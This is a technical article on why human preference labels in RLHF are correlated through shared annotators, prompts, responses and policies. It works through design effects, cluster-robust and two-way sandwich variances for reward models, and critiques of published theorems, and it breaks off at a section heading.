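# Clustered annotators, prompts and policies in human preference data, and the uncertainty of learned rewards

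## Why preference labels are not independent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer, and each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, to many thousands of these labels, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. People also use preference labels to rank finished models. A policy is the model, or version of a model, that wrote a response. A reward estimate is a quantity learned from the labels, which may be a coefficient in the reward function, a difference in reward between two responses, or a policy's rating.

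Preference labels are rarely independent, because the same people, prompts, responses and policies recur across many labels. A reward estimate needs an error bar because it comes from a sample, but the usual error bar treats every label as independent evidence.

### One row, and the model fitted to it

PRISM is a public data set in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), uses one row of it as a running example. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the participant preferred this answer. A row holds a prompt, two responses, the language models (policies) that produced them, an annotator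 and the annotator's choice.

The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into rewards. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.50 chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 0.73 chance if the rewards differ by 1, and a 0.88 chance if they differ by 2. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these chances unchanged, so preference data can only be used to estimate differences between rewards.

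In the simplest reward model, r is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. Length might be one feature, but in practice most are numbers that a language model computes internally. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses. The fit maximises a sum of log-likelihoods, one term per row. Each row also adds a term to the information about the weights. If the rows are independent, inverting the total information gives the variance of the estimates, and the square root of that variance is the standard error.

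Suppose there are only two policies and no other features, and policy P wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons with policy Q. The estimated difference in rating is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, its standard error is 1/√(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.065, and the 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.28 to 0.53. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of such intervals are supposed to contain the true difference. This row-independent interval looks like solid evidence that P is better.

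The problem starts with the use of a single function r for all preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways in which human preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption: they can be cyclic, and they differ between annotators. The differences between annotators matter more for error bars, because part of what the model treats as random noise in one annotator's choice is really that person's taste, which will also affect their next label.

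### What two rows can have in common

The table gives five invented rows. Each of the last four has something in common with row 1.

| Row | Annotator | Prompt | First response (policy) | Second response (policy) | In common with row 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | President | a (P) | b (Q) | |
| 2 | Ann | Recipe | c (R) | d (S) | annotator |
| 3 | Ben | President | e (R) | f (S) | prompt |
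| 4 | Cem | President | a (P) | g (R) | response a, hence also prompt and policy |
| 5 | Dee | Poem | h (P) | i (S) | policy P |

**Same annotator.** Suppose Ann likes long answers more than most people do. The model will underpredict her choice of the longer response in both row 1 and row 2, and both rows will push the estimated weight on length upwards. This can be hard to see in her residuals (choice minus predicted probability). If the longer response appears first in half her rows, the residuals are positive on average in that half and negative in the other, so they average out to about zero overall. But the residual multiplied by the difference in length, which is the row's score contribution, is positive on average in both halves. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) constructed a data set that shows the same effect in ordinary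 regression. Within its 100 clusters, the residuals had a correlation of 0.001 and so did the regressor, but their product had a correlation of 0.500, and clustering changed the standard error a great deal. So finding no correlation among an annotator's residuals does not show that her rows are independent.

A second label on the same prompt usually adds less information about a model's average performance than a label on a new prompt. In the extreme case, one answer is plainly wrong. If twenty annotators compare Flan-T5-XXL's answer about the president with GPT-4's, nearly all will choose GPT-4's because Flan-T5-XXL missed the question. Their twenty labels give little more information about GPT-4's average lead over all prompts than one label would. Most prompts are less extreme. In MultiPref, a data set that Jha analyses in *Whose Gold?* (2026), two crowdworkers and two screened experts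 judged each of 10,461 comparisons, producing about 42,000 labels. The two experts disagreed on about half of the comparisons, so a second label on the same pair clearly adds some information there.

Preference labels that share a response are not independent, because the quality of a policy's responses varies from sample to sample. If response a is better than policy P's typical output, it is more likely to win against both b in row 1 and g in row 4, and both comparisons make P look stronger than it is. When an annotator ranks four responses, the ranking produces six pairs, and each response appears in three of them.

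**Same policy.** A policy's habits affect all its responses. Suppose P writes long answers and is also unusually accurate. A reward model with a feature for length but none for accuracy will attribute P's wins in both rows 1 and 5 to length. Having many prompts and annotators does not help if only a handful of policies wrote the responses. This is common in RLHF. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on the subject, describes the standard practice of collecting comparisons on responses from the current family of models. P's accuracy is a source of error when estimating the effect of length, but it is part of what an estimate of P's own rating should capture.

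Real data sets mix these patterns. In PRISM, as Jha notes, each conversation belongs to one participant, so two annotators never judge the same item, and rows with the same prompt also have the same annotator. MultiPref has several annotators per prompt and several prompts per annotator, so rows can be linked through a shared annotator or a shared prompt.

### How much correlation costs

A cluster is a set of rows that share an annotator, prompt or policy, so their errors may be correlated. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two labels from the same cluster. If each label's error is the sum of a part common to the cluster and a part specific to the row, ρ is the common part's share of the total variance. When all of the error is common, ρ is 1 and every label in a cluster has the same error.

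The cost follows from adding up variances. Suppose there are C clusters of n labels each, N = Cn in all. Every label has error variance v, two labels in one cluster have covariance ρv, and labels in different clusters have covariance zero. (Abadie and colleagues give this as the textbook structure.) The sum of the n errors in one cluster has n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms:

variance of a cluster's sum = nv + n(n − 1)ρv = nv[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

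Adding C independent clusters and dividing by N² gives the variance of the average over all labels:

variance of the average = (v/N) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the rows were independent, the variance would be v/N. The factor in square brackets is the Kish design effect. Dividing N by it gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. For a regression weight, the factor also depends on how correlated the feature differences are within clusters. The general remedy is to work with the score contributions directly, as cluster-robust variance estimates do.

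Because ρ is multiplied by n − 1, even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which each cluster is a group of annotators who share an employer, region and working conditions, and each annotator gives one label. With 200 annotators per group and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so 1,000 annotators count as about 48 independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, they count as about 25.

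These figures are only illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the correlations. They say that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators. The design effect is very sensitive to this correlation. At ρ = 0.01 it would be 2.99, and the 1,000 annotators would count as 334. Even a correlation that small, which is easy to overlook, would make the standard error 1.7 times as large as the row-independent one. In the comparison of P and Q above, a design effect of 20.9 multiplies the standard error by 4.6. The interval for the difference in rating then runs from −0.17 to 0.98, so the data no longer show which policy is better.

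The effective number of labels also has an upper limit, C/ρ, which it approaches as n grows with C fixed. The video benchmark *WorldJen* (2026) collected 2,696 votes from seven annotators. If votes by the same annotator had a correlation of 0.1, these would count as about 68 independent votes, and a million more from the same seven people could raise that to at most 70. Adding annotators would raise the limit.

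### A lean that everyone shares

The design effect describes lost precision, meaning that estimates scatter more widely around the true value. Bias shifts the centre of that scatter and needs separate treatment.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model separates bias from correlation. If a fraction f of labels come from annotators under conditions, such as prolonged stress, that shift the chance of preferring some kind of response by δ, the average preference moves by fδ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a true 0.50 becomes 0.53, which adds about 0.12 to the fitted difference in reward. The correlation ρ affects how precisely the study measures 0.53, but not the size of the shift. They have not yet tested their hypothesis that working conditions shift preferences this way, but the arithmetic holds for any bias that moves the affected labels in the same direction.

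More data makes the problem worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 1,000 independent labels, the interval around 0.53 runs from 0.50 to 0.56. With 10,000, it runs from 0.52 to 0.54 and excludes the true value. Clustering by annotator does not help, because it estimates error from the differences between annotators, and a bias they all share equally produces none. Lambert lists several possible shared biases: a preference for wordy answers, undue weight on how a response begins, and sycophancy, where people reward a response for agreeing with them. He adds that instructions to annotators often do not cover sycophancy and similar biases.

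Comparing labels from two groups of people can reveal a bias specific to one group. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. Some of that disagreement is chance, since two pairs of annotators from the same group would also sometimes disagree. The six policies ranked in the same order with either group's labels, but Jha warns against being reassured by this. Switching groups typically moved a policy's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points, and two adjacent policies in the ranking, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of changing places. He does not treat either group as the correct one, and it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which one is. If the aim is to learn what crowdworkers prefer, the experts' different preferences are not errors.

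### Which population the interval is about

A 95% confidence interval is built to cover the true value in 95% of repeated studies, so its width depends on what would change from one repetition to the next. Suppose seven annotators label a data set. If the claim concerns only these seven, they would take part in every repetition, so their tastes are fixed and the differences between them are not sampling error. If the claim concerns people like them, each repetition would use a new group of seven, and the interval should include the variation that comes from which annotators are drawn.

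Abadie and colleagues use a simulation to show how much ordinary and clustered standard errors can differ. They created a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. A treatment lowered the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and raised it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They drew 10,000 random samples, each containing 1% of the units and including some from every cluster. The ordinary standard error averaged 0.007, and its intervals covered the true average effect 95.0% of the time. The clustered standard error averaged 0.051, and its intervals covered the true effect every time, so they were far too wide. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been right and the ordinary one wrong. Abadie and colleagues write that both are correct "but for different estimands", meaning the quantities a study sets out to estimate.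 In preference data, the clusters would be annotators, half of them drawn to long answers and half to short ones.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the same work, argues against clustering by habit. Correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason to cluster, because outcomes are also correlated within age cohorts and genders, and hardly anyone clusters by those. Clustering whenever it makes the standard error larger, as many researchers do out of caution, can also do harm. In a simulation built on US census data, with every state in the sample, the clustered standard error was more than seven times too large. The ordinary standard error was less than a third of what it should have been, and its intervals covered the truth only 47% of the time. With the paper's proposed correction to the clustered variance,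 the intervals covered the truth 97% of the time.

Two facts about the design should decide the matter instead, on their account. One is whether the population of interest contains clusters that the sample missed. The data cannot reveal this, and the researcher has to know it from elsewhere. The other is whether the treatment came to whole clusters together. For preference labels the second has a direct counterpart in the way comparisons reach annotators. If Ann judges all the contests between P and Q while Ben judges those between R and S, Ann's taste is mixed up with P's lead over Q, and her rows need to count as a cluster even when nobody cares about annotators beyond the present ones. (The formal results cover linear estimators. A reward model is a logistic regression, so the principle carries over more safely than the formulas do.)

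For most claims about reward models, this argument supports clustering by annotator. Its objection to conventional clustered errors applies mainly to studies that have sampled most of the clusters they care about, such as all the American states. A few hundred annotators are a tiny part of any population whose preferences a developer would want a reward model to represent, and Abadie and colleagues find the conventional clustered variance approximately correct in such cases. The exception is a panel whose verdict is the standard by definition, such as a company's own safety reviewers. Prompts can be treated as given when reporting a score on a fixed test set, but not when predicting how a policy will perform with new users. Policies can likewise be treated as given when ranking six particular models, but a claim that people reward length should also hold for models that were not in the data.

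Liu and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether RLHF should target average preferences, those of a subgroup or those of an individual. Whichever target is chosen, a vendor usually hires the annotators, and they are seldom a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. An interval clustered by annotator generalizes to the other annotators the vendor might have hired. It applies to a model's users only to the extent that they share those annotators' preferences.

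## Cluster-robust variance for a learned reward

The design effect gives the right correction when clusters are equal in size and all pairs of labels within a cluster have the same known correlation, ρ. Preference data rarely meet these conditions, because annotators label different amounts of data and care about different features, and ρ isn't known in advance. A cluster-robust variance doesn't require them, because it estimates the correlation from the fitted model's errors. Computing it adds one step to the usual standard error calculation.

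### From one comparison to the usual standard error

Most theory about reward estimates assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the vector of features and θ is the vector of weights. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) take φ from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, hold it fixed, and fit θ. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, φ has 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B.

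For each row i, the calculation needs four quantities:

- the feature difference, zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, first response) − φ(xᵢ, second response);
- the predicted chance of choosing the first response, pᵢ = σ(θᵀzᵢ);
- the residual, eᵢ = cᵢ − pᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise;
- the score contribution, sᵢ = eᵢzᵢ.

Suppose length is the only feature, the first response is one unit longer, and the model gives it a 0.6 chance of winning, but the annotator picks the shorter one. Then z = 1, and the residual and the score contribution are both −0.6, so this row pulls the weight on length down. Maximum likelihood finds the weights at which the score contributions of all rows sum to zero, Σsᵢ = 0.

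How far the weights move in response to an imbalance depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood. This is the Hessian, taken here with its sign reversed so that it is positive:

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ.

With a single feature, zᵢzᵢᵀ is just zᵢ², and the row above adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Expanding the balance condition around the true weights gives, to first order,

θ̂ − θ ≈ H⁻¹ Σsᵢ, and therefore Var(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹ × Var(Σsᵢ) × H⁻¹,

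with the score contributions evaluated at the true weights. Statisticians call this product a sandwich, because the same matrix stands on both sides of the term in the middle.

The usual standard error relies on two assumptions about that middle term. The first is that the Bradley-Terry probability is right for every row, so eᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The second is that no two score contributions are correlated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Under both assumptions, the middle term is H and the sandwich simplifies to H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹, the inverse information used for the row-independent interval.

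### Summing by annotator before squaring

One-way clustering keeps H on the outside and replaces the middle. For each annotator a, add up the score contributions of all their rows, Sₐ = Σ sᵢ. Then square these sums and add them over annotators:

V_annotator = H⁻¹ (Σₐ SₐSₐᵀ) H⁻¹.

Suppose Ann has four rows, each with a score contribution of 0.5 or −0.5. Squaring the contributions and then adding them gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, whatever their signs. Adding them first gives 2 if all four are positive, and squaring that gives 4. If two are positive and two are negative, the sum is zero and Ann contributes nothing. The results differ because the square of the sum also includes the products of every pair of Ann's contributions. These products reflect the correlation between her rows, and can lower the variance as well as raise it.

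The estimate allows any pattern of correlation within an annotator's rows, and annotators may differ in how many rows they have. It assumes only that different annotators' score contributions are uncorrelated. The price is that the middle term now rests on A independent pieces, where A is the number of annotators, and with few annotators it is itself a noisy estimate. (Software usually multiplies it by a factor such as A/(A − 1), and small A calls for stronger corrections.)

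V_annotator is also limited when features far outnumber annotators. The sums Sₐ add to zero at the fitted weights, so 40 annotators supply at most 39 independent directions. With 4,096 features, V_annotator is therefore exactly zero in at least 4,057 independent directions of the weight space. This doesn't harm an interval for one contrast chosen in advance, which needs only one number from each annotator. But a procedure that searches the whole weight space for low-variance directions will find thousands in which the estimated variance is zero but the weights are still uncertain.

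### Clustering by annotator and prompt together

Ann's rows share Ann, and rows about the South African president share a prompt. Choosing one kind of cluster leaves the other correlation out. The standard remedy, from Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), computes three sandwiches and combines them:

V_two-way = V_annotator + V_prompt − V_both.

In V_prompt, the sums run over all rows with the same prompt. In V_both, they run over rows that share both the annotator and the prompt. A pair of rows that shares only an annotator or only a prompt is counted once, in V_annotator or V_prompt respectively. A pair that shares both is counted in each of those terms, so subtracting V_both prevents double counting. When each annotator sees each prompt only once, V_both is the sandwich variance with each row as its own cluster. Pairs that share neither are omitted, even if the same policy wrote a response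 in each row.

Economists used this formula for years with little proof behind it. According to Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, Cameron and his coauthors supported it with simulations but did not show that the variance estimate converges to the right value or that the estimates approach a normal distribution. Davezies and colleagues prove both. Their results extend to nonlinear models, including logit models, fitted by maximum likelihood as if rows were independent, so they cover a Bradley-Terry reward with fixed features.

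For preference data, their conditions are that relabelling the annotators or the prompts does not change the distribution of the data, that rows sharing neither an annotator nor a prompt are independent, and that the smaller of the two cluster counts grows. Because of the last condition, a million prompts do not help if there are only seven annotators. The first condition fails for data collected in successive rounds if the annotators or prompts in later rounds differ systematically from those in earlier ones.

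In a grid with a row for each annotator and a column for each prompt, the theory allows empty cells, but the average number of labels per cell must approach a positive value as the grid grows. With 400 annotators, 2,000 prompts and 10,000 labels, about 99% of the cells are empty. Earlier work by MacKinnon and colleagues, which Davezies and colleagues discuss, covers the case where nearly all cells become empty, but only for linear regression. Large preference data sets are often closer to that case but are fitted with a logistic model, so neither proof fits them perfectly.

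The subtraction can also produce a negative variance. Suppose two annotators each judge the same two prompts, with score contributions of 1 and −1 for one annotator and −1 and 1 for the other. The contributions sum to zero for each annotator and for each prompt, while the four squares add to 4, so the middle term is 0 + 0 − 4 = −4. With many features, the variance can be negative in some directions of the weight space and not in others, and the matrix is then not positive definite.

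The usual repair is to set the matrix's negative eigenvalues to zero and rebuild it from its eigenvectors. This makes the matrix positive semidefinite, but it can leave a variance of zero, which is hardly more believable than a negative one. Davezies and colleagues propose another estimate that is positive by construction, and in their simulations it performed better than the standard one when there were few clusters. A cruder safeguard is to compute the row-level, annotator-clustered, prompt-clustered and two-way standard errors for the contrast of interest and report the largest. This takes little extra computation, since the first three are used to calculate the fourth, and a large gap between them is itself informative.

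### The interval for a reward difference

A user of a reward model wants to know whether one response really scores higher than another. Let d be the difference between their feature lists. The estimated reward difference is dᵀθ̂ and its 95% interval is

dᵀθ̂ ± 1.96 × √(dᵀVd),

where V is whichever variance matrix suits the design. (With few clusters, 1.96 is too small.)

Using the difference d accounts for the covariance between the two responses' rewards. The variance of the reward difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice this covariance. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, add the two variances without subtracting the covariance term. Their reason is that the responses come from different language models and can be treated as independent given the prompt. But the responses are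 already fixed when their rewards are compared, so the uncertainty comes from θ̂, which both rewards share.

Leaving that term out can make the interval too wide or too narrow. Two almost identical responses have a reward difference very close to zero with almost no uncertainty, yet adding their variances gives a wide interval. If the two feature vectors are exact opposites, the sum is half the true variance, and the interval is about 30% too narrow. For responses that are not independent, the paper also offers an upper bound on the variance, the square of the sum of the two standard errors. If V is correct, this bound is never too low, but dᵀVd is exact and just as easy to compute.

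An interval for a single reward is hard to interpret in any case, because preference data identify only differences between rewards. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so comparisons between them contain no information about its weight. The difference between the two rewards can be estimated, but the uncertainty about either reward alone is unlimited.

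### Where the extra variance comes from

Clustering by annotator widens the interval when annotators value a feature differently. Suppose annotator a's weights are θ + uₐ, where the personal deviation uₐ has mean zero and variance T (a matrix if there are several features). Suppose also that A annotators do equal shares of similar work, so each contributes H/A to the total information H.

Near the true weights, a deviation of uₐ shifts the expected sum of annotator a's score contributions by about (H/A)uₐ. Multiplying by H⁻¹ and adding over annotators turns this into (1/A)Σuₐ, the average deviation of the people who happened to do the work. Its variance is T/A. The random noise in individual choices still contributes H⁻¹, so

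Var(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹ + T/A.

Adding rows raises H and shrinks the first term, but only adding annotators shrinks the second. If annotators do unequal amounts of work, T/A becomes T times the sum of their squared shares of the labelling, which is larger. When one person does half of the labelling, for example, this term is at least T/4. The approximation is first-order because the logistic curve bends, so a single weight fitted to people with different weights is slightly nearer zero than their average.

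Only some of an annotator's personal quirks enter T. For example, an annotator who judges 250 pairs, with choice probabilities near 50%, might have two quirks that each shift the log-odds by 0.3. In every pair, one response is one unit longer than the other, and the software places the longer one on the left or right at random.

A habit of choosing the left response, for example, raises the residual by about 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 in every row. The score contribution multiplies this by z, which is 1 when the longer response is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The shifts therefore have random signs and mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 0.075 × √250 = 1.2. This is too small to notice against the ordinary noise in the choices, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √250 = 7.9.

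The other quirk is a taste for length like Ann's. It raises the score contribution by 0.075 whichever side the longer response is on, so randomising the order does not reduce it. The total is 0.075 × 250 = 18.8, which is more than twice the noise and grows in proportion to the number of rows.

If the order is not random, the ratings are no longer protected against annotators' habit of choosing the left response. When a new policy's response always appears on the left, this habit inflates its rating.

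### An example with 10,000 comparisons

The following numbers are constructed to show the sizes involved. They do not describe any real data set.

Suppose a study has 10,000 comparisons and the reward has one feature, length, which differs by 1 or −1 between the two responses in every comparison. Choice probabilities are near 50%, so each comparison adds about 0.25 to H, and H is about 2,500. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the standard error is √(1/2,500) = 0.020.

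Forty annotators each judge 250 pairs. Their personal weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is mild. If people on average ignore length, someone one standard deviation above the average picks the longer response 57% of the time, and someone one below picks it 43% of the time. The comparisons use 2,000 prompts with five labels each, assigned to annotators at random. The weight on length also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5, since people may welcome a long answer to a request for a recipe but resent one to a yes-or-no question. As with annotators, this adds the variance between prompts, divided by the number of prompts, to the variance of the estimated weight.

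| Design | Choice noise, 1/H | Annotators, 0.3²/A | Prompts, 0.5²/2,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rows, 40 annotators | 0.000400 | 0.002250 | 0.000125 | 0.053 |
| 100,000 rows, same 40 annotators | 0.000040 | 0.002250 | 0.000125 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 rows, 400 annotators | 0.000400 | 0.000225 | 0.000125 | 0.027 |

The two-way standard error in the original design is about 0.053, more than two and a half times the row-independent one. Suppose the fitted weight on length is 0.08. The row-independent interval, from 0.04 to 0.12, appears to show that people reward length, but the two-way interval, from −0.02 to 0.18, includes zero, so the data don't establish that they do.

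Collecting ten times as many rows from the same people and prompts reduces the standard error only to 0.049, and adding still more rows could never bring it below 0.0487. The row-independent standard error falls to 0.006, so the larger study's reported interval understates the uncertainty by more than the smaller study's does. Spreading the original 10,000 rows over 400 annotators reduces the standard error to 0.027 without any extra labels, though recruiting and training ten times as many people adds costs.

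Annotators contribute more to the variance than prompts here, even though the weights vary more between prompts, because there are fifty times as many prompts as annotators. Clustering by prompt alone would give 0.023 and miss nearly all of the added uncertainty. The intraclass correlation of the score contributions within an annotator is only about 0.02, but it has a large effect because each annotator has 250 rows.

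### When a shared prompt matters

Two people who label the same pair will often agree, but their score contributions are correlated only through the part of that agreement that the model did not predict.

Suppose 95% of annotators would prefer GPT-4's answer about the South African president, and two annotators drawn independently from that population compare the answers. If the model predicts 0.95, each residual averages zero, and so does their product, because one annotator's choice doesn't help predict the other's. If the model predicts 0.60, both residuals include the same error of 0.35. Their product then averages 0.35² ≈ 0.12, against an average squared residual of 0.17, so most of the squared residual comes from the model's error, which affects both labels.

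Prompt clustering therefore reflects how badly the reward model fits particular prompts. It matters most for a plain rating of policies, which predicts the same chance of winning on every prompt. If policy P usually wins on coding questions and usually loses on poems, the rating model underestimates P's chance of winning on coding questions, so its errors on those labels tend to go in the same direction. A reward model with good features for the prompt and response has less of this error. In the constructed example, letting the weight on length depend on the type of question would absorb some of the variation between prompts.

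An ordinary reward model has no such feature for annotators, because the reward r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the response. A larger or better network can predict the average verdict on each pair more accurately, but every annotator's personal taste remains in the residuals. Clustering by annotator is therefore still necessary even when the reward model has made clustering by prompt almost redundant.

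### Networks that have memorised their labels

The sandwich estimator treats the residuals as if they were the true errors. This works when there are many more rows than weights, because no single row can then pull its prediction far toward its own label. Reward networks are often far from meeting this condition. A theorem of Cover's (1965) implies that a linear model with 4,096 features has an even chance of perfectly separating 8,192 comparisons labelled by coin flips, even though such labels contain no preferences. A network that also trains its internal layers has much more freedom to fit them.

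If 70% of annotators agree on each pair in a set, calibrated predictions of 0.70 leave an average squared residual of 0.21. A network that has learned to give a probability of 0.98 to whichever choice was recorded leaves residuals that are all 0.02 in size, with an average square of 0.0004, about 500 times smaller. Because the network has fitted each label individually, the residuals no longer show an annotator's taste for length.

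The curvature is also wrong, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.21 to about 0.02. With the features held fixed, the row-independent variance H⁻¹ is roughly 11 times too large, and the sandwich variance is between four and five times too small. The two should agree when rows are independent and the model is correct, but here they differ by a factor of 49, and neither measures how much the reward would change with new annotators.

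One remedy is to use held-out residuals. This involves splitting the prompts into, say, five groups, training on four, predicting the labels in the fifth, and repeating until every row has a prediction from a network that was not trained on its prompt. Both H and the clustered sums are then computed from these predictions. Splitting rows at random is not enough, because the training set may then contain another label on the same pair, which the network can use to predict the held-out label. Leaving out whole annotators as well is cleaner, but with 40 or more of them, each has only a small influence on the fit. Held-out residuals include the network's own prediction errors, so they tend to make the interval too wide, which is better than making it too narrow.

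The formula still treats the features as fixed. If training also changes the internal layers, a different set of annotators would have produced different features, and the formula does not account for that variation. Retraining the entire network on resampled annotators and prompts does, but it requires many training runs. Theory is of little help here. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term for the reward function's curvature that does not shrink as data accumulate, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

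### What the published theorems assume

Several papers give formal guarantees for rewards learned from comparisons. Three of them show how the assumption of independent rows enters, and all three state their assumptions explicitly.

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fitted weights. When the feature differences cover every direction, their result says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

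‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ C√[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)],

where d is now the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, γ is a lower limit on p(1 − p), and C is an unspecified constant. The size of the error on the left is a weighted one that counts directions more heavily where the data have large feature differences. Since C is unspecified, nobody can compute an interval from the bound directly. Its content is the rate: the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

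The proof treats the compared pairs as given and puts all the randomness in the labels. It collects the residuals at the true weights into a random vector "with independent components" and applies a concentration inequality that needs this independence. Sharing prompts or responses is therefore harmless, as long as the Bradley-Terry model is correct for every pair. Sharing annotators with different tastes is not. In the constructed example, the bound implies that ten times the rows should cut the error by a factor of 3.2, whereas the standard error actually falls from 0.053 to 0.049. (For rankings split into pairs, the same paper derives a sandwich that adds up the scores within a ranking before squaring, but it treats separate rankings as independent even if one person made them all.)

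Zhu and colleagues also use the bound to train policies, so it affects more than error bars. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which maximising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however large the data set. Their alternative, pessimism, avoids this failure by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty comes from the information calculated as if rows were independent, so it falls on features that the comparisons cover poorly. Adding the term T/A would also penalise features that the comparisons cover well but people disagree about. A policy trained with the published penalty could rely heavily on such a feature even though 40 annotators are too few to justify it.

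The second result comes from *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing which pairs of responses to label. The method draws half of the pairs from the current policy. In each of the other pairs, one response comes from a version of the policy tilted towards higher reward and the other from a version tilted towards lower reward. Feng and colleagues prove that the fitted parameters are asymptotically normal, with covariance at most a constant times the inverse of an information matrix. The theorem is broader than most because it does not require the reward to be linear, but it does require that the model can represent the true reward.

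The derivation uses a sandwich with the same outer matrices as the cluster-robust one. But Feng and colleagues draw prompts independently and let each label depend only on the prompt and the two responses. The middle matrix therefore contains no products between different rows, and the inverse information matrix bounds the whole sandwich. The model does not represent annotators. The theorem also assumes a fixed sampling distribution, while in the paper's online experiments the policy that writes the responses changes after every training step in response to earlier labels.

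The experiments cannot reveal the missing term because a single reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, supplies every label, so there are no differences in taste between judges. Feng and colleagues report savings of over 40% in annotation and computing costs in one setting, and better pairs may well bring savings with human annotators too, but the gain in precision would be smaller than the theorem suggests. If better pairs doubled H in the constructed example, the row-independent standard error would fall from 0.020 to 0.014, but the two-way standard error would fall only from 0.053 to 0.051.

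Liu and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on heterogeneous feedback, do model differences between annotators. They multiply the reward difference by a scale that depends on the annotator's recorded characteristics, such as age or gender:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(scale × [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]).

A large positive scale means the person reliably picks the response with the higher reward, a scale near zero means they choose almost at random, and a negative scale means they tend to pick the worse response. The paper estimates the scale and the reward weights together and proves that both estimates are asymptotically normal. Its interval for a reward includes the uncertainty from estimating the scale.

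This improves on assuming that everyone is equally reliable, but it removes the dependence between an annotator's rows only under narrow conditions. The scale multiplies the whole reward, so it cannot change the relative importance of features. Suppose Ann and Ben care equally about accuracy, but Ann also likes length and Ben is indifferent to it. Rescaling one shared reward cannot reproduce both of their preferences, so Ann's taste for length stays in her residuals. The scale also depends only on what the study recorded. Two women of the same age receive the same scale, and any lasting difference between them stays in the residuals of all their rows.

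If the recorded characteristics explained every lasting difference between annotators, the labels would be independent given those characteristics, and the inverse information would be the right variance even with many rows per person. One could test this by summing the fitted model's score contributions by annotator, which should then leave the standard errors about the same. Liu and colleagues instead assume that samples are independent and identically distributed. In their simulations, the 95% intervals covered the true parameters 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 samples. These results confirm that the formula works under its own assumptions, but the simulations draw prompts, responses and annotator characteristics from normal distributions and include no annotator who returns with the same unrecorded taste.

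Liu and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote that paper, acknowledge the gap in their survey, writing that inference for RLHF has to deal with dependence as well as a wrong model, and that valid methods for adaptively collected comparisons from varied annotators remain "largely open". That seems right for adaptive collection and trained networks. But when the reward is linear in fixed features, and many annotators and prompts were assigned independently of earlier labels, the results of Davezies and colleagues already supply most of the missing theory. The calculation needs only the annotator and prompt identifiers alongside each label.

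## Comparisons that share a response or a policy

Two-way clustering misses any correlation between rows that share only a policy. Clustering by prompt already covers rows that share a response, because each response belongs to one prompt. But if the variance is computed as if all rows were independent, shared responses alone can make the interval far too narrow. Rows share responses whenever a developer turns rankings into pairs.

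### Rankings split into pairs

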